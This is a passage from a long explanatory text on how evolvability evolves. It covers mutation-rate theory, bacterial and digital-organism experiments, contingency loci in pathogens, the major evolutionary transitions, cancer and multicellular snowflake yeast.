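The principle can fail when a modifier has direct effects. In some RNA viruses, an enzyme that doesn't proofread copies the genome faster, which can be an advantage whatever the mutations do. It can also fail when the environment keeps changing, because the population never settles into equilibrium. Suppose that only dry-year plants survive dry periods, that only wet-year plants survive wet ones, and that the weather switches every *n* generations. A surviving line must change type once in each period and stay the same for the other *n* − 1 generations. If it changes type with probability *u* per generation, the chance of this is

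*u*(1 − *u*)^(*n* − 1),

which is greatest when *u* = 1/*n*. For a switch every 100 generations, the best rate is 1%. A rate of 0.1% gives about a quarter of that success, and a rate of 10% gives less than a thousandth. *Evolution in changing environments* (2014) extends models of this kind to random and uneven changes. Bacteria can evolve something similar, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) reports of a stretch of DNA that mutates 10,000 times faster than normal.

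### By-products and surviving lineages

A feature that helps later adaptation may spread because it is useful immediately. Duplicating a gene can immediately give an organism more of an enzyme it needs, and also leave a spare copy that can evolve later. Andreas Wagner argues that mutations with both immediate and later benefits may not be rare. Kirschner and Gerhart suggest that selection for robust, flexible development may have increased evolvability in a similar way, since an embryo that copes with accidents can also cope with some mutations.

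*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes how Jeff Clune and colleagues found such a by-product in simulated neural networks. The networks had to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks that were slow to adapt to new tasks. When the researchers also selected for fewer connections, the networks became modular. Real nerve connections use space and energy, so animals' nervous systems could become more modular without any selection for adaptability.

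Altenberg proposed a related explanation based on the origin of new genes. Each new gene affects a somewhat random set of traits, and it is more likely to persist if it improves something without disturbing traits that already work well. Genes with limited side effects therefore accumulate, and later mutations in them also tend to have limited side effects. Unlike hitchhiking, this process doesn't require the new gene to stay linked to later improvements, so it can work in sexual species.

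In yeast, a protein called Sup35 normally helps end the production of other proteins at the right point. It can also turn into a prion, a misfolded form that makes other copies misfold. The cell then reads past some of its stop signals, which exposes hidden genetic variation and changes how well the yeast grows in different environments. The immediate use of this is less clear. In *Evolving evolvability*, Partridge and Barton (2000) asked whether Sup35's ability to form a prion evolved to promote adaptability. The exposed variation isn't enough to show that it did, because a fault in a useful protein would have the same effect.

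Evolvability can appear to increase even when it makes no difference to reproduction. If half the lineages in a population often produce new forms, the other half rarely do, and both reproduce equally well, the two halves will still be about equally common after many generations. But the more changeable lineages will be spread over many more forms, so a naturalist who counted forms instead of individuals would conclude that evolvability had increased. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013) demonstrates this effect in simulations, along with a real increase that occurs when changeable lineages reach empty niches first and their descendants fill them.

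Evolvable lineages may also last longer, a form of lineage selection. Asexual species occur as scattered twigs on the tree of life rather than large, old branches, and biologists have long taken this as a sign that such species adapt poorly and die out. Emma Goldberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the nightshade family in 2010. Species that can fertilize themselves gave rise to new species more often than those that need a partner, but they also went extinct more often, and overall the lineages that need a partner diversified faster.

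Selection among lineages is slow because species often last a million years or more, whereas a type with even a small advantage can take over a population within a thousand generations. Lineage selection can preserve sex if asexual mutants appear rarely enough, but it can seldom stop an alternative that needs fewer resources from spreading within a species. Extinction rates may also differ for other reasons, such as the size of a species' range.

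### Past environments as training data

Hitchhiking improves evolvability only through particular mutations that have already succeeded. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can also accumulate information about patterns in past environments, which can help it adapt to new ones. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) explains that, in their comparison, evolution can become better at future adaptation for much the same reason that a learning system can generalise to data it has not seen. Past environments serve as the training data and the developmental system as the model, which mutation and selection adjust.

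Selection for immediate benefits can improve the ability to evolve. Suppose long forelegs and long hind legs are best in some centuries and short ones in others. A developmental link that makes both pairs grow more or less together helps in both periods. A link between leg length and ear length would help only when the environment happened to favor changing both in the same direction, and would do harm the rest of the time. Selection therefore tends to build up links between traits that have repeatedly been useful together. Neural networks can learn associations by a similar rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time.

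Suppose an animal has eight traits, each with two possible states. Each past environment favored the same state for all of the first four traits and the same state for all of the last four, though the two blocks could differ. Without links between traits, reversing a block takes four mutations, and the intermediate forms may survive poorly, but if the traits in a block are linked, one mutation can reverse all four. The two blocks can combine in four ways, and even if the animal's ancestors experienced only three of them, one or two such mutations can produce the fourth.

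However, the linked system easily produces only four of the 256 possible combinations of the eight traits. If a new environment favors one state for two traits in the first block and the opposite state for the other two, the links hinder adaptation. Selection in past environments can improve future adaptation only if future environments share some of the same structure.

Computer simulations support both parts of the argument. Kounios found that simulated organisms adapted faster to environments their ancestors had encountered. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) applies the idea to rugged fitness landscapes, where a population can easily get stuck on a low peak. But Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues showed that development can "overfit", reproducing past forms so closely that it cannot produce useful new ones. Random variation in the environment and a penalty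 on developmental connections reduced overfitting, as comparable methods do in machine learning.

In 2007, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had asked the more basic question of what selection could learn in a realistic number of generations. In his model, organisms respond to combinations of conditions, and an "ideal function" lists the most beneficial response to each combination. Selection acts only on average performance. Valiant showed that if all combinations are equally common, some simple rules can evolve efficiently, such as responding only when every condition in a certain set is present.

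Other rules cannot evolve this way, even though they are easy to state. Suppose that the best rule is to respond when an odd number of conditions in some set are present. With 20 conditions, there are 1,048,576 possible sets. A rule based on any wrong set agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so a rule that is wrong by just one condition survives no better than any other wrong rule. A program that can examine individual examples can find the set with simple algebra, so evolution is a weaker learner than some others. Valiant's ideal function is only his description of which responses are beneficial, so it doesn't imply that the environment evaluates them.

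### How much of this did selection do?

Michael Lynch has made the broadest case against adaptive explanations of evolvability. In a small population, drift overwhelms weak selection. Lynch argues that many multicellular species have long-term effective populations below 10,000, meaning that they experience as much drift as an idealized population of that size. In such a species, an advantage much smaller than about one in 20,000 barely affects whether a gene spreads. The indirect benefits of changes in genome structure could easily be smaller than that, so mutation and drift may explain much of the structure that others attribute to selection for evolvability.

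Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains mutation rates by the balance between selection and drift. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so selection favors more accurate copying. But each further improvement prevents less harm than the last, until the benefit is too small to overcome drift. Drift is weaker in larger populations, so they should have lower mutation rates. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) reports that population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates across cellular life. This is good evidence that mutation rates can stay above zero without selection keeping them there because they aid adaptation.

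The same hypothesis may explain the high mutation rates in some bacteria under stress. Stressed cells use error-prone copying enzymes that they otherwise rarely need. These enzymes may be inaccurate simply because cells seldom use them. If an enzyme copies only a thousandth as much DNA as the main one, its errors do much less harm overall, so selection to make it accurate is correspondingly weak.

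Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy also objected in 2006 that a feature can help populations adapt without selection having favored it for that reason. In Sober's terms, there may have been selection *of* evolvable organisms without selection *for* evolvability. Pélabon and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no study of mutation under stress had convincingly shown selection acting directly on evolvability. They also argued that adaptive explanations of evolvability generally need selection among groups or lineages, because selection among individuals cannot favor a trait for benefits that only their descendants may receive.

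The hitchhiking mutator is a partial counterexample to this objection. It does spread through its descendants' success, but those descendants compete within one population, and it can spread in a few hundred generations rather than millions of years. Lynch's argument also need not apply to mutations that raise fitness immediately, since their spread doesn't depend on a weak second-order benefit. But selection for the immediate benefit then explains their spread, and the gain in evolvability is at least partly a by-product.

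Weinreich and colleagues reply more generally by treating modifier genes as regulators of noise. In their model, offspring vary at random around an average phenotype, and their growth rate falls with the square of their distance from the best phenotype. Noise with standard deviation σ lowers the average growth rate by σ². If the average phenotype is already the best, every change is harmful and selection favors less noise, consistent with the reduction principle. If the average is some distance from the best, some changes are improvements.

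For example, suppose the average phenotype is two units from the best one. With σ = 0.05, the average loss is 0.0025, but helpful changes bring an average gain of 0.16. With σ = 0.4, the average loss is 0.16, and helpful changes bring an average gain of 1.12. Increasing the noise eightfold therefore multiplies the loss by 64 and the gain by only 7. Weinreich and colleagues infer that an intermediate amount of noise should be best. They expect this amount to be higher when the environment changes quickly and when noise genes remain linked to their effects for longer.

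Selection can favor either less noise or more, depending on population size. In a moderately large population, selection against the many harmful changes is the first effect to overcome drift, so selection can favor less noise. In a very large one, so many individuals carry a high-noise gene that some produce a rare improvement before harmful mutations eliminate them, so selection can favor more noise. The same theory can therefore accommodate both Lynch's drift barrier and successful mutators.

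The model also requires no foresight, because noise spreads only if the improvements it has already produced outweigh the harm. But the best amount of noise is still a prediction from a deliberately simple model, and it depends on whether, in living populations, each increase in noise does more harm and brings less benefit than the last. The noise is also equally likely to push a trait in either direction. It can explain why a population has more or less variation, but not why a mutation changes four related traits together and leaves the others alone. Pélabon and colleagues report that experiments using selection to change such links have been inconclusive, perhaps because they ran for too few generations.

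## What have experiments on the evolution of evolvability found?

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made the survival of bacterial lineages depend on their ability to evolve. For three years they required lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to mutate back and forth between two forms, and they replaced each lineage that failed with a copy of one that had succeeded. In one lineage, a stretch of DNA evolved to mutate about 10,000 times faster, and its mutations switched the bacteria from one form to the other.

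### Mutate or die out

The bacteria grew in unshaken tubes of broth. One form overproduces cellulose, which holds the cells together in a mat at the surface, and the other makes none. Once a mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose do well in it. When these cells have used up the oxygen in the broth, mutants that form a mat do well again. Selection inside each tube therefore favored a switch to the other form, if the right mutation arose.

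Each lineage began a round as a single colony of one form. Mat-formers grew for six days and the other form for three. The researchers then spread a diluted sample on a plate, where the two forms make different-looking colonies. They used one colony of the new form to start the next tube, so every switch needed a new mutation. If the plate had no such colony, they declared the lineage extinct and used a random number generator to pick a surviving lineage to replace it.

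Four groups of eight lineages, called metapopulations, went through this regime separately. In two of them, lineages with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the normal rate. A third metapopulation died out at the 48th switch. The fourth kept a normal mutation rate across most of its genome but evolved the fast-mutating stretch. As lineages began to switch through mutations in that stretch, the share that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. If those risks were constant, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row would rise from 5% to 35%.

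### How a repeat became a switch

The fast-mutating stretch lies near the start of the gene *pflu0185*, whose protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. If a mutation disables the gene, the molecule builds up and the cells form a mat. They stop forming mats if a later mutation restores the gene.

The ancestral gene contains the letters GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. While a cell copies its DNA, the new strand can come loose and reattach in the wrong place, which biologists call slipped-strand mispairing. If the new strand's second GGTG pairs with the old strand's first GGTG, the cell copies the next seven letters again, which gives GGTGCCCGGTGCCCGGTG.

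Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence shifts every later group and the gene no longer makes a working protein. A later slip between the DNA strands can remove the extra copy, which repairs the gene. Adding two more copies also repairs it, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three. Each added copy gives the strands another place to mispair, so a longer run of copies mutates faster.

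To measure how much faster, the researchers joined *pflu0185* to an antibiotic-resistance gene that was one DNA letter out of its reading frame. Only cells in which a new mutation had corrected the frame could survive the antibiotic.

| Bacteria tested | Extra copies of the seven letters | Rate of shifts, relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 | 1 |
| After 41 switches | 0 | 3 |
| After 42 switches | 1 | About 450 |
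| After 58 switches | 5 | More than 10,000 |

The rate had already tripled before the lineage gained an extra copy. By the 41st switch, *pflu0185* and the DNA just before it had collected 24 mutations, each of which had caused a switch. Some weakened the protein, so the cells formed a mat. Others then made the cells read the gene more often, which produced enough of the weakened protein to stop cellulose production. In the end, the cells read the gene 30 times as often as their ancestor had. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to mutation, so slips became more likely. Each mutation had spread because it helped the cells immediately, and the greater chance of slips was a by-product.

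Selection among cells would not have favored the repeat itself, because cells that lost part of the gene formed mats just as cells with the extra seven letters did. But some kinds of damage were hard to reverse, and lineages with that damage died at the next switch. Cells with the extra copy were about five times as likely to survive that switch as cells with any other mutation, though the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 12.9).

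The repeat arose and took over in only one metapopulation of four, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen. A follow-up gives firmer evidence about how selection acts on an existing repeat. Barnett and Rainey's team started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller, and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those died out at the second. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies instead. After ten switches they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

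Fast switching also left lineages more time to adapt in other ways, a benefit the researchers had not expected. During the six-day phase, 21% of the switches made through the repeat came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. Two such mutations in one lineage together made its mat-forming cells about 40% fitter. Because the rest of its genome mutates at the normal rate, a fast-switching lineage also avoids the load of harmful mutations that a mutator carries.

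*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* presents the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. This holds for the lengthening of the repeat, but not for the 24 mutations that prepared the way for it. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) goes further and wrongly says that the results challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The lineage had already made the same switch dozens of times, and the repeat helps only while that switch remains useful. It would not by itself protect the bacteria from a new antibiotic.

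### Were the researchers the judge?

In one respect, the experimenters were evaluators of value. They checked each plate for a colony of the required form and ended any lineage that lacked one, which is a standard of worth that people chose and applied. They also applied it strictly, because they diluted the six-day samples so much that one colony on the plate stood for about 40 million cells in the tube. A lineage with a million cells of the required form would have had only about a 2.5% chance of passing, although that many cells could easily found a new population in the wild.

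The researchers also arranged for lineages to reproduce. Without replacements for the dead lineages, all four metapopulations would have died out early. Rainey writes in *Thinking about evolvability in terms of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that the team "scaffolded Darwinian properties on lineages of cells". Barnett and colleagues themselves call the regime contrived.

But nobody scored the lineages on their ability to evolve. The researchers checked only which forms were present and filled each vacant place with a survivor drawn at random, so a lineage that switched easily had no better chance of being drawn than one that had barely managed it. They found the repeat afterwards, by sequencing the bacteria's DNA. The experiment is good evidence that evolvability can improve without anyone judging it. It cannot show that lineages die and replace one another in this way without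 experimenters imposing the process.

### Switches in wild bacteria

Many disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions inside their hosts. The immune system learns to recognise a protein on their surface and kills the cells that display it, so a lineage survives only if some of its cells have changed the protein. When a few cells pass to a new host, the lineage has to produce its variants again.

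These bacteria have fast-mutating stretches of DNA, called contingency loci, much like the one that evolved in the laboratory. An average bacterial gene mutates about once in a billion cell divisions, but a contingency locus can mutate as often as once in a thousand, according to *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis*. In *Neisseria*, the group that includes a major cause of meningitis, the usual mechanism is again slipped-strand mispairing, as *Microevolution and Its Impact on Hypervirulence, Antimicrobial Resistance, and Vaccine Escape* explains. Experiments had confirmed this kind of switching in 26 genes of *Neisseria meningitidis* when *In-silico prediction and deep-DNA sequencing validation indicate phase variation* (Siena, D'Aurizio and colleagues, 2016) found signs of it in 115. Even 26 independent on-off switches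 allow about 67 million combinations.

Repeats are unevenly distributed across the genome. *Mathematical and Live Meningococcal Models for Simple Sequence Repeat Dynamics* notes that essential genes tend to lack them, as one would expect if switching off such a gene killed the cell. But the presence of a repeat does not prove that selection favored switching. In *Simple sequence repeats in Haemophilus influenzae*, Power, Sweetman and colleagues (2009) found some repeats that did not vary between strains and others whose variation had no apparent link to gene activity.

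The Lyme disease bacterium, *Borrelia burgdorferi*, allows a better test. It has one active gene for a surface protein called VlsE and about 15 silent partial copies of that gene. During an infection it pastes pieces of the silent copies into the active gene, and in infected mice new versions replace nearly all the old ones every 14 to 28 days. The cell makes no protein from the silent copies, so a change in one is useless until a piece containing the change reaches the active gene, perhaps many generations later.

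In *Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability* (2013), Graves, Ros and colleagues compared the silent copies within each of 12 strains. An excess of DNA differences that would alter the protein, relative to those that would not, is a sign that selection has favored diversity. All 12 strains had such an excess in the parts that correspond to the protein's exposed loops, which antibodies recognize, and it was statistically significant in ten. The parts that correspond to the protein's framework had none. The silent copies cannot have acquired this pattern from successful versions of the active gene, because pasting goes only from the silent copies to the active gene. The best explanation is that lineages with more varied silent copies lasted longer in their hosts.

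This evidence is less direct than the *Pseudomonas* experiment because it relies on inferring past selection from DNA sequences. But no researcher chose the selection rule or removed the losers. The immune system distinguished between cells by the proteins they displayed, not by how readily their descendants could change those proteins.

### Mutators that rise and then slow down

Mutators took over two of the *Pseudomonas* metapopulations and six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations, the latter with mutation rates about 100 times the ancestral rate. In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) date the first repair defects in those six populations to between generations 1,250 and 34,750. They conclude that the defective repair genes probably spread by hitchhiking.

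In three of the six populations with high mutation rates, new single-letter mutations later became clearly less frequent. One of these populations had become a mutator when a repeat in a repair gene grew from three copies to four. By generation 42,250, bacteria that had gone back to three copies had taken over, and the mutation rate was close to its original level.

In another population, the mutation rate fell only partway back to normal. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load*, estimate that one mutation raised the rate about 150-fold and that later ones cut it by 40–60%. The experiment's website, The LTEE, explains why a partial cut could be better than a full return to normal. If a mutation rate 100 times normal slows growth by 2%, halving the rate recovers 1%, and returning it to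 normal recovers almost all of the 2%. But bacteria with the halved rate still produce 50 times as many beneficial mutations as bacteria with the normal rate. While the population is still adapting, that advantage can easily outweigh the remaining 1% loss in growth.

The mutation rate can also drop quickly once a challenge stops getting harder. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes *E. coli* that evolved mutators while adapting to ethanol. Their mutation rate fell when the ethanol concentration stayed constant. The researchers found no reversals of the original DNA repair defects, so they infer that other mutations had compensated for them.

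Repeated challenges can raise the mutation rate again. In one experiment, *E. coli* that already mutated about 100 times faster than normal faced lethal doses of three antibiotics in turn. When the drug that was easiest to resist came first, the final survivors in both trials mutated another ten times faster, and all ten that the researchers examined had a second broken repair gene. When the hardest drug came first, only one of 11 survivors had a significantly different mutation rate. Starting with the easiest drug probably left more survivors, which were more likely to include a rare cell with two broken repair genes. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* points out that harmful mutations eventually limit such increases.

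How soon that happens depends on how harmful the typical mutation is. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice and found mutators with mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal. These coexisted with slower-mutating bacteria for more than 1,000 generations. The researchers infer that a typical harmful mutation reduced its carrier's fitness by no more than 0.01% per generation.

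Lineages can differ in evolvability even when their mutation rates are the same. In 2011, Robert Woods and colleagues compared bacteria from generation 500 of one of Lenski's populations. The bacteria whose descendants later took over were less fit at that point than rivals whose lineages died out. When the researchers restarted evolution many times from both kinds, the eventual winners tended to end up fitter. One of the rivals' early mutations seems to have made a later improvement less useful to them. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports that the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential to adapt. Nobody enforced the death of lineages in this population. Ordinary competition was enough to favor the more evolvable lineage, because both kinds lasted long enough for the difference in potential to matter. But the winners had this potential by luck, and the result does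 not show selection building it up step by step.

A source of useful mutations can later hinder adaptation. Lenski's bacteria contain insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, where they often disrupt genes. In one population, the most active insertion sequence became about eight times as common after some of its early insertions proved beneficial. That population ended up with the lowest fitness, according to Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues (2021) in *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment*. Across the nine populations with reliable measurements, those with more insertion-sequence mutations tended to be less fit after 50,000 generations (a correlation of −0.91). The correlation does not prove that the insertions limited fitness, but it fits the idea that early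 gains prevented later ones.

### Two kinds of evolvability in digital organisms

In bacteria it is hard to tell how much of a lineage's evolvability comes from its mutation rate and how much from the particular mutations available to it. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, separated the two using computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program had 100 instructions. Programs that performed certain logical tasks received more processing time, which let them copy themselves faster. The rewarded tasks alternated between two sets, A and B, and programs lost processing time for performing tasks from the set not currently rewarded.

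After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and made every version of it that differed by one or two instructions, more than three million in all. They counted how many were perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The mutation rate was the same in all these populations.

| How the environment changed | Median number of mutants suited to the opposite environment |
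|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Random set of rewarded tasks, about every 30 generations | 16 |
| A and B alternating, about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B alternating, about every 30 generations | 45,802 |

At the intermediate pace, about 1.5% of the small changes to a program adapted it perfectly to the other environment. The lineages had evolved to a point where one or two mutations could switch their adaptation from one environment to the other. Random environmental changes at the same pace had almost no such effect, so the same conditions had to return for it to occur.

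When mutation rates could also evolve, they fell to very low levels in constant environments, as the reduction principle predicts. When the two environments alternated about every 30 generations, populations that started from the same rate ended with rates more than 100 times higher than those in constant environment A.

The researchers then rewarded 127 new tasks. Populations that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate did about equally well whatever environments they had come from, so having old solutions within reach, which had helped in old environments, did not help in new ones. Among populations whose mutation rates had evolved, those from the intermediate alternating regime acquired a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for populations from environments that had changed every three generations. To check that the mutation rate was the cause, Kumawat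 and colleagues gave the evolved rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiment. The same differences appeared, so high mutation rates did help in new environments.

People wrote the rewards for tasks, but nothing in this world evaluated evolvability. Unlike in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, no one removed lineages that adapted too slowly. Instead, competitors that copied themselves faster overwrote them. However, the programs were asexual and could not sense which environment they were in, and the penalties ruled out generalists that did well in both. Mutation was therefore the only way to keep up.

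### When evolvability fails to evolve

Where selection has shaped which mutations are likely, and not just how many occur, the same challenges have kept returning and lineages that adapted too slowly have died out. Experimenters eliminated the slow lineages in the *Pseudomonas* tubes, and the immune system does so in infected animals. These conditions make selection for evolvability possible but do not guarantee it.

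Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, tested how far the outcome depends on the particular pair of challenges. They simulated organisms, each a row of cells with a network of genes that turned one another on and off. As an organism developed, its cells produced a two-dimensional pattern, and its fitness was the pattern's similarity to a target. The target alternated between two patterns at a fixed pace. The researchers tested 105 pairs of targets and examined 15 pairs in detail.

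In two of the 15 experiments, evolvability increased in the sense meant here, with a growing share of offspring fitter than their parents after each change of target. In two others, the organisms instead evolved to use the starting state of their cells, which changed with the target, as a cue for which pattern to make, so they no longer needed a mutation to switch. Some could make the correct pattern from starting states that their ancestors had never encountered. In many of the experiments, evolvability did not increase by any of the researchers' measures.

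Populations evolved under alternating targets consistently became more robust to mutation, and their average fitness was generally higher than in populations with a single target. The fitness of their best members was less predictable. With some pairs of targets, many mutations in a population adapted to one target improved its match to the other, while with other pairs almost no mutation made any difference and the population was worse placed to adapt than organisms with random gene networks. Neither the number of active cells in the targets nor the overlap between them predicted which would happen. The best predictor Petak and colleagues found was how much the mutants of the fittest organism varied in their fitness for the next target, which accounted for about half of the differences after they excluded two outlying pairs.

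## What did the major transitions change in how evolution works?

The bacteria in these experiments became better at evolving, but they still reproduced by dividing in two. A few times in the history of life, evolution made a more basic change, either to the unit that reproduces or to the way information passes between generations. In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named these events the major transitions. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that the transitions changed what later lineages could evolve, even though the pressures behind them may have been as ordinary as selection for stability.

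### From free genes to human societies

According to *Early evolution without a tree of life*, the original list had eight entries: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus), sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* reports that Szathmáry's 2015 revision has seven. He made chromosomes part of the first transition, dropped sex as a separate entry and added plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis.

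| Transition (2015 list) | Approximate date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Protocells | More than 4 billion years ago | Unit: genes in one compartment survive or perish together |
| Genetic code and proteins | More than 4 billion years ago | Inheritance and range: separate molecules store information and do the cell's work |
| Eukaryotic cells | By 1.65 billion years ago | Unit: a host cell and a bacterium reproduce as one |
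| Plastids | By 1.05 billion years ago | Unit and range: a cell gains photosynthesis from a captured bacterium |
| Multicellular organisms | By 1.6 billion years ago; animals by 570 million | Unit and range: bodies with many types of cell |
| Colonies with sterile workers | About 150 million years ago | Unit: the colony reproduces through a few members |
| Societies with language | Probably by 135,000 years ago | Inheritance: people pass on unlimited learned information |

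The dates are rough. The earliest two rest on a 2024 estimate by Edmund Moody and colleagues that the last common ancestor of all living cells lived about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor already had the genetic code. The date for language comes from the earliest known split between living human populations, all of which can speak. Szathmáry no longer lists sex as a separate transition, but it changed inheritance by combining variants from two parents.

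Critics objected that the original list lacked unity. Language, for example, did not turn independent humans into parts of a larger individual, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes a narrower list that includes only new units of selection, namely protocells, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms and colonies. But a new channel of inheritance can also change how evolution works, so the original list is more useful here.

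Chromosomes show how such a change can spread because of an immediate benefit. Suppose that a protocell needs ten different genes, has two loose copies of each, and divides at random. A daughter cell gets at least one copy of a given gene with probability 3/4, but at least one copy of all ten with probability (3/4)^10, or about 6%. If each set of ten genes is joined in a chromosome, the chance rises to 75%. Cells with chromosomes would therefore leave many more working daughters straight away. Chromosomes also allowed large networks of genes to build up later, but they could spread without that benefit.

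### How do separate units become one?

Selection within a group favors members that take more than they give, like the defectors who cut a population's average offspring from 7 to 5. A new individual can form only if something limits this advantage. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, and egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners. Multicellular bodies and insect colonies are fraternal. The eukaryotic cell is egalitarian because its mitochondria descend from a bacterium unrelated to the host cell.

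In many multicellular species, each body grows from a single cell. Suppose that half the cells in a pond cooperate and half cheat. If each group forms from ten cells picked at random, 99.8% of groups contain both types, so cheats nearly always have cooperators to exploit. If each group grows from one cell, it contains only one type until a new mutation arises, and cheats can exploit only other cheats. Relatedness within the group is then 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection favors a cell's sacrifice whenever the other cells together gain more than it loses. This single-cell stage can arise without any plan, when a cell drifts away and founds a new group.

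Members can also police one another. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15 on average. A worker therefore gains by removing other workers' eggs, and no bee has to evaluate what is good for the colony.

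Division of labor makes it harder for members to leave the group. The alga *Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 small cells that swim and up to 16 large ones that reproduce. The swimming cells usually leave no descendants, but they help reproductive cells that carry the same genes. Once members specialize, mutations can also cause a member to lose abilities that others provide, much as tapeworms lost their guts.

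Many animals set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. Their offspring then can't inherit a mutation that arises in a liver cell and makes it divide faster.

Selection can favor cooperation between unrelated partners when both come to be passed on through the same offspring. A mitochondrion reaches new hosts almost only through its host's young, so whatever helps the host reproduce usually helps the mitochondrion too. The match is imperfect because mitochondria usually pass only through mothers. In some plants, mitochondrial mutations that stop pollen production can spread if the plants make more seeds. Genes in the nucleus that restore pollen then spread, as suppressors of segregation distorters do.

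### Why cancer persists

Cancer occurs when cells escape these restraints. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* places it in the context of the major transitions, in which cells gave up independent reproduction. Tumor cells vary, pass on their mutations and compete for space. Selection within the body therefore favors those that divide faster, hide from the immune system or survive a drug. This is evolutionary suicide on a small scale, because a successful tumor usually kills the host and dies with it.

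A few cancers outlive the animal they arose in by spreading to others. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes tumors that spread between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. The dog tumor's cells descend from a dog that lived thousands of years ago, and they usually pass between dogs during mating. They now form a separate lineage that lives as a parasite on dogs.

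Selection among bodies works against cancer. Elephants have far more cells than humans in which a tumor could start, but they also have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while most mammals have one. This gene helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. But a tumor that appears after an animal has finished breeding hardly affects how many offspring the animal has, so selection does little to prevent it. The transition to multicellular life reduced conflict among cells enough for bodies to work, but did not eliminate it.

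### Snowflake yeast

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015) showed that disrupting one gene, *ACE2*, keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers. The cells then form branching clusters that look like snowflakes. When a branch breaks off, it grows into a new cluster of closely related cells.

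In 2018, researchers at Georgia Tech began a long experiment with these clusters. They set up five populations that could not use oxygen, five that could use it but lived mainly on glucose, and five that had to use it. Every day they let the clusters sink through liquid and transferred those that settled fastest. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations.

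All five populations without oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometers, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells in a typical cluster rose from about 100 to 450,000. In competition with the ancestor, the evolved clusters went from 52% to 99.9% of the mixture in three days. The oxygen-using populations stayed microscopic. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to competition for scarce oxygen, which does not easily reach the inner cells of a large cluster.

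The clusters' size was initially limited because cells pressed against one another as they multiplied, until the cluster broke. The cells evolved from nearly round to 2.7 times as long as they were wide, which at first left more space between them. Later the branches became entangled, so a cluster could stay together even when links between its cells snapped. Over the course of this evolution, the clusters went from weaker than gelatin to as strong and tough as wood.

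To check whether separate clusters were sticking together, the researchers grew red and green versions of an evolved strain in the same flask. After five rounds, all 70 clusters they examined were a single color. Another kind of yeast, called floc, does form groups this way and reaches a visible size much more easily. But *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* argues that growth from related cells is the better foundation for long-term adaptation, because selection can then act on whole groups with less conflict inside them.

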